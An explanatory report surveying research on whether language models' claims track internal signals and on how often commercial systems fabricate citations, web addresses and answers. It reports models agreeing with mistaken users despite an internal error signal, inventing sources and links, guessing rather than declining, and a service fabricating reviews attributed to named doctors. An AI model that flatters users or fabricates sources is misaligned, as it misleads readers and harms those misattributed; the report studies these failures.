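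Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This is good evidence that the heads help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. But if only these heads detected errors, accuracy should have fallen too, so it seems more likely that several parts of the model detect errors and that these heads use that information to affect whether the model agrees. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy also didn't change, but it stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

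This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that models treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. A model could contain a signal that a statement is probably wrong, and the user's opinion could still outweigh it. Pandey uses "know" and "lying" only for the presence of this signal, and doesn't claim that the models intend to deceive.

The signal also survived training that made models less sycophantic. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ only in their later training. The rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell from 57 to 51. Removing the signal's direction from the activations raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. The newer model's resistance to sycophancy seems to depend more on the signal, so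 ordinary training may already tie what a model says to the signal to some extent.

However, all of Pandey's tests used a single turn, and a signal that is reliable on the first turn may not be reliable later. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on first answers and applied it unchanged to later ones. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after a user asked again, the answer's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. A probe that worked less well on the second turn could produce some of this rise, because wrong answers start with low scores and have more room to go up. The result also didn't hold up on new questions in four of the other five models.

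As the user kept talking, Qwen's stated confidence fell, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns. A developer who wanted to match the model's wording to its confidence would have to choose between these two measures.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true. When you assert that it is raining, you present yourself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that you do. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, understand why the sentence is absurd.

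They asked whether such a sentence made sense when a speaker called Robin sincerely said it. Overall, the models accepted it less often than a coherent sentence and more often than a flat contradiction, as people do. In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and added "but I don't believe that". With reasoning on, this change raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for a coherent control sentence. The models' judgments therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting the claim or only reading it aloud.

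Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models work this out by thinking about what a speaker would say. They described twelve situations and asked each model which sentences Robin might say in each. Separately, they gave it a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow

$$P(\text{situation}\mid\text{sentence})\propto P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{situation})$$

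If a model predicts that Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, it should rule out that situation when given the sentence, but the models often didn't. In one situation, Robin has seen evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Many models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and would never say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, they treated this situation as quite possible. With reasoning on, the models failed to rule out 27–58% of such situations, depending on the model family.

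The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore's paradox and applied the rule that asserting something implies believing it. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, but this reasoning and the mismatch together suggest that the models had learned a rule about these sentences.

Every question in the study was about Robin, so it tests how models understand speakers, not what the models themselves believe. A model could answer all the questions correctly and still assert a date to which it assigns a low probability. To test the model's own commitments, researchers would have to compare its assertions with its other outputs or internal representations about the same claim, as the studies of role-play do.

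### Changing for the right reasons

A model can hold a claim even if its representation of the claim changes. A representation that stayed the same after the publisher's correction in the Aldermere conversation would be as useless as one that changed with every role. Drift is a problem only when it happens without a good reason, as it did with Lampinen and colleagues' scripts, which gave the model a part to play but no new evidence.

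A more direct test would apply the same probe after the user's unexplained doubt, after a role-play in which the bridge opened in 1936, and after the correction. If the score for 1931 fell only after the correction, developers would have found an internal state worth tying the model's statements to. They would still need to silence or alter that state, as Pandey did, to find out whether it affects what the model says. They would also need to check that training hadn't just taught the model to produce activations that score well on the probe.

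Even a good result would cover only part of what a speaker takes on in making a claim. It could show that the model keeps a claim until it has good reason to give it up, and perhaps help the model word the claim with the right confidence. But it couldn't show that the county history supports the date, or who will answer to the user if the date is wrong.

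## How reliable are the claims and citations of systems in use?

Companies already sell chatbots that combine several of these methods, typically by searching the web, citing what they find and sometimes declining to answer. Most of the experiments described so far tested one method at a time, often on a small open model, so they don't show how often a commercial system gets a claim or a citation wrong. Larger tests of commercial models provide better evidence, but each measures a different kind of error.

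### Does the cited source contain the claim?

For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and put them to models released between August and December 2025. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The researchers instructed the tested models to cite a source beside each factual claim. To save money, they judged only 500 conversations: 100 in each of the first three subjects and all 200 about programming.

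In law, research and medicine, they took five claims from each answer and checked each one like this:

1. A program searches for the cited source and fetches its full text, including PDFs.
2. It picks out the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether the source exists as described, and whether it supports everything in the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if either part of the third step fails. Two graduate students checked about 120 claims from the research questions by hand. The automatic judge's verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time, so some of these verdicts are hard for people too.

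In the legal questions, a claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or page number, or supports it only partially, so some of the "hallucinated" claims are true. But claims without a citation are not counted, so a model could improve its score by citing only its safest statements.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
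| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly through improvements in research and medicine. But with search, Opus did slightly worse at programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at law.

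The programming row shows the share of whole answers with at least one invented package, function or similar error. If an answer makes five function calls and each has a 7% chance of being wrong, about 30% of such answers will contain a mistake. The averages mix rates per answer with rates per statement, so 29% in programming may reflect far fewer errors per statement than 29% in medicine.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the source itself was missing or misdescribed. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives roughly the share of claims whose cited source is real and correctly described but doesn't support them.

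| Research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Source correct, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

With search, GPT-5.2 mostly stopped citing papers that don't exist, but it was about as likely as without search to cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain. Checking that a paper exists doesn't catch this second kind of error. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says the answers to the questions should not change over time.

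Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, and research papers less often. Opus may therefore have scored better partly because it chose pages it could read. Choosing those pages is sensible if the alternative is citing a paper after reading only its abstract, although an expert might still want the paper.

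### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 wrong references in the first turn and repeated 34 of them later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256.

These numbers are too small to explain much of the rise by themselves, though an early mistake can also mislead a model even if the model doesn't repeat the same reference. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. For law, the simulated user had instructions to ask a question that was "specific and focused on legal precedents", and specific questions call for details that fewer documents contain. Asking the same follow-up questions in fresh conversations would separate the effect of early mistakes from the effect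 of harder questions.

In programming, the rates fell with each turn. These conversations usually start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves the model fewer chances to invent anything.

A separate test used 350 short questions to study when models decline to answer. Some of the questions about artworks and research papers were about real but obscure items, and others were about items the researchers had made up. The models declined more often when the item didn't exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains a little information about obscure items, enough to make a guess worthwhile under the usual way of marking tests. A small-town bridge like the one at Aldermere would be such an item, so a model would be more likely to guess its opening date than to admit ignorance.

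More reasoning had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Newer models did better. With reasoning off, GPT-5 averaged 71.8% in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% that December, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better than any in the table.

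### Does the cited page exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a simpler check on many more citations. They tried to open the web addresses that commercial systems cite. If an address was dead, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if the archive had a copy, and hallucinated if it didn't.

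Ten systems answered 100 research requests in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The table shows five of the ten. Both percentages are shares of all the addresses each system cited.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
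| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

For each of the ten systems, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than the other systems, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the higher rate mostly reflects Gemini's results. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the average for ordinary search systems.

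None of the dead addresses given by GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models was in the archive. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models made up addresses instead of copying them from search results, but they can't inspect the products to confirm this. A few stale links are reassuring by comparison, because a system that does search will sometimes pick up a page that has since disappeared.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented. This gap raises the rates, although Rao and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds.

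They also tested three newer models on a larger set of questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 addresses were dead. The share of dead addresses varied most between fields for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

### What a link checker can fix

Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth, which tries each address and looks up the missing ones in the archive. They gave it to three models so that each could check its links and replace bad ones before finishing its answer. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

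This is a large improvement for a simple tool, but the figures for GPT-5.1 look too good. The program still classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as probably invented, which seems inconsistent with a total of only 0.6% dead. It also couldn't classify 19.7% of them, often because the site blocks automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of such addresses from the three models in a real browser, 89% worked or were blocked. If the other 11% were dead, and the same share applied to GPT-5.1, its total of dead addresses would rise by about two percentage points.

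The model also has to act on the checker's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the checker and then proposed the same bad addresses again, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links still didn't work.

A working link doesn't establish that the page supports the claim, because the checker tests only whether the page loads. If the model replaced an invented address for the Aldermere county history with the town council's home page, the new link would pass even if the page never mentioned the bridge. Most of the failures with search on Fan and colleagues' research questions involved a real source that didn't support the claim, so the checker would miss many of them. Even when a page does support the claim, the model may not have used it to produce the claim.

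### How often does a model guess?

A system may also answer without citing anything. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's original test, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

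$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. This differs from how often its answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out every question the model got right. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
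|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable model | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Cautious model | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 29% |

The knowledgeable model has the higher hallucination rate, but the answers it gives are more likely to be correct. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the knowledgeable model learned the answers to four of the eight questions it declined, its rate would rise from 60% to 75%, even though it would make no new mistakes.

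The latest rates in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest. The lowest rates are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. It is a tiny model by current standards, so its rate is presumably low because it declines most of the questions.

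Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of all the questions correctly. The firm also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 implies it got about 12% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of around 57%. About 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, a share similar to that of the knowledgeable model in the table.

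The net score is a better guide for most users because it doesn't penalise a model for learning more. But a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the score favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, which is too low a threshold for some uses.

These results aren't comparable with those from before October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, and added new ones. Most models scored lower on the new set. In September, it had reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the questions have changed, the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse since September.

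More knowledge can come with more guessing. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score didn't change.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra measure different things, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 is more reliable. The first is a share of claims that came with citations, averaged with a share of programming answers. The second is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Rao and colleagues' 3–13% is a share of web addresses, and a long report can contain a hundred addresses.

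The tests can also give different results for the same answer. Suppose each included the question of when the Aldermere bridge opened. The old county history gives the date as 1931, but the bridge actually opened in 1936.

| Answer | HalluHard | Web-address check | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931", with a link to the county history | Supported | Link works | Wrong |
| "1936", with a link to the county history | Hallucination | Link works | Right |
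| "1936", with an invented source and address | Hallucination | Probably never existed | Right |
| "I don't know" | Not counted | Nothing to check | Not attempted |

The best answer for a reader would be "1936" with a link to the publisher's correction, and it would pass all three tests. But a system could improve on any one test without giving that answer more often, for example by citing outdated sources accurately, linking to working but irrelevant pages, or declining every hard question.

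HalluHard tests the first requirement for commitment, that a claim has grounds that can be shown, and the web-address check tests a small part of it. AA-Omniscience tests part of the second requirement, that the wording of a claim matches how likely it is to be true. It covers only the choice between answering and declining, and gives no credit for hedging an answer, as in "probably 1936".

The simulated user in HalluHard asks follow-up questions but isn't instructed to doubt an answer or supply a correction. The three-turn test therefore doesn't measure whether a system keeps a sound claim under pressure or withdraws a bad one. GPT-5 nano's repeated bad links are the nearest thing to a failed retraction in these results, and they occurred before any user had seen the answer. None of these tests could measure the fifth requirement, that someone answers for a false claim, because it isn't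 a property of the model's output.

### Who answers for an invented citation

Rao and colleagues mention cases where invented references caused trouble outside a test. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A paper with authors at Tsinghua University was withdrawn from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after reviewers noticed AI-generated references.

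In both cases, people had put their names to the text before anyone relied on it, like a user who sends an email drafted by a chatbot. The lawyer was responsible to the court for the brief, whatever tool had helped write it. Courts and conferences could therefore deal with invented citations under their existing rules, without deciding whether a chatbot can assert anything.

Responsibility for a claim is harder to assign when a system gives it directly to the reader. Rao and colleagues also report that Perplexity AI, a search service that answers questions in its own words, fabricated reviews and attributed them to named doctors. No lawyer or author had adopted those reviews, so the company is the only obvious party to hold responsible. The doctors also had grounds for complaint, even if they had never used the service.
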